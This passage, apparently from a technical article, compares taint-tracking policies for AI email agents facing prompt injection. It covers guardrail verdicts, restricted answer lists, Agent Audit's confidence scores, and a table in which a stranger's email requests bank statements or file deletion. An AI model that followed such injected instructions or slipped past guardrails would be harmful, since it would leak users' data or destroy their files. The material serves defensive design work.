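The number of bits also doesn't measure harm. In the refund email example, the planner might check whether the head of department has approved the claim. A wrong answer of "true" is only one bit, but it is all the attacker needs. Costa and colleagues suggest a list with three options: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email. An attacker could cause any of these, so a developer should include only options that would be acceptable for a stranger to choose. GitHub's allowlist of personas works because a visitor who chooses "pirate" does no great harm.

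Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so their results don't show how well the method works. Garby and colleagues object that when FIDES lets a short answer through, nobody looking at that run can tell an intended exception from a leak.

A guardrail's verdict is a yes-or-no answer, so a planner can see it without being exposed to an instruction. The danger comes from the email that the system lets through with the verdict.

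Longer answers need to keep their labels after the agent stores them. To add a meeting to a calendar, for instance, the second model has to extract a title, which could contain anything the attacker wrote. If the calendar doesn't keep the label, another agent may read the title as trusted text the next day. BazookaMusic's trial found a similar path in a real product, where a program stored interview transcripts in a database and later put them into a model's prompt.

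### Lowering confidence instead of clearing taint

Since a guardrail is useful but unreliable, a tool could record a state between tainted and clean. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for AI agent code that does this with ordinary sanitizers. The scanner gives each possible vulnerability a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 in a function that an agent can call as a tool and 0.55 in an ordinary function. If it sees a sanitizer on the path, it keeps the finding but reduces the score "by ×0.20".

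If that means multiplying by 0.20, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.18. Agent Audit suppresses findings below 0.30 as probable false alarms, so a single sanitizer would have much the same effect as dropping the finding. But the finding stays on record, and other evidence can affect its score.

Some of the checks that qualify for this reduction are weak. One is *isinstance*, a Python function that checks a value's data type. Using it to confirm that a value is text rules out no injections, although confirming that a value is a number rules out most of them. The review of BazookaMusic's Python alerts was stricter and did not count a test for text as sanitization at all.

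Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities in its developers' benchmark and raised six false alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they set the confidence thresholds by trial rather than deriving them from a formal model. This approach is reasonable for a tool that helps a programmer decide what to inspect first.

A running agent can't use such a score in the same way. It has to decide whether to send a message, so the system must turn the score back into a yes or a no. The score would also be hard to interpret, because an attacker who had practised on a copy of the guardrail could send an email that gets an excellent score.

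Graded labels would also be difficult to combine. With ordinary taint, adding another untrusted document to an untrusted context doesn't change the context's label. With graded labels, the small risks from each document would add up, so the context of an agent that reads many documents would soon exceed any sensible risk threshold.

### The email agent under both policies

Suppose the agent that answers overnight emails receives a stranger's request for the user's bank statements, and the guardrail fails to flag it. The table compares a system that clears taint when an email passes the guardrail with one that never does. Both systems enforce the two rules about trusted actions and permitted readers.

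| Situation | Taint cleared if the email passes | Taint kept |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner reads | The stranger's full text | A variable name and a choice from a short list |
| The email asks for bank statements | The trusted-action rule allows it, and only the reader rule can stop it | The planner never reads the request, and both rules would block it |
| The email tells the agent to delete files | The agent may do it | The trusted-action rule blocks it |
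| The email proposes a meeting | The agent can handle it freely | The agent can add an event if the developer allows strangers to trigger this |
| The email asks when the user is free | The reader rule blocks the answer if the calendar is private | The same |

Under the first policy, the reader rule still protects the bank statements, but nothing protects the files, because deleting them doesn't send data to anyone. Systems that clear taint on a guardrail's verdict therefore depend on the guardrail most for actions that do damage without revealing secrets, such as deleting files, changing passwords or paying a fraudulent invoice.

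A system can keep the taint and still let the agent reply to strangers. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a system could label the address as trusted even though the email's text isn't. A second model could then draft the reply from the email alone. If that model has no access to the user's files, an injection can make it write something silly or embarrassing but can't make it reveal a bank statement.

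The agent will have to ask the user to approve the rest, including any reply that uses private information. These requests make keeping the taint tiring for the user, and Costa and colleagues note that an attacker can also try to deceive the user into approving.

A guardrail can reduce this burden without clearing any taint. The system can use it to withhold suspicious emails before they reach the agent or the user, and keep treating the emails that pass as untrusted. The rules still apply to any malicious email the guardrail misses, so that email can't authorise a consequential action. A false alarm, however, keeps a legitimate email from the user, so the developer can choose a lenient threshold to reduce false alarms.

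The refund email is still hard to handle under either policy, because the user may not know whether the head of department approved the claim. But a system that keeps the taint won't issue the refund based only on the stranger's email, and it can require the agent to check a trusted record of approvals first.
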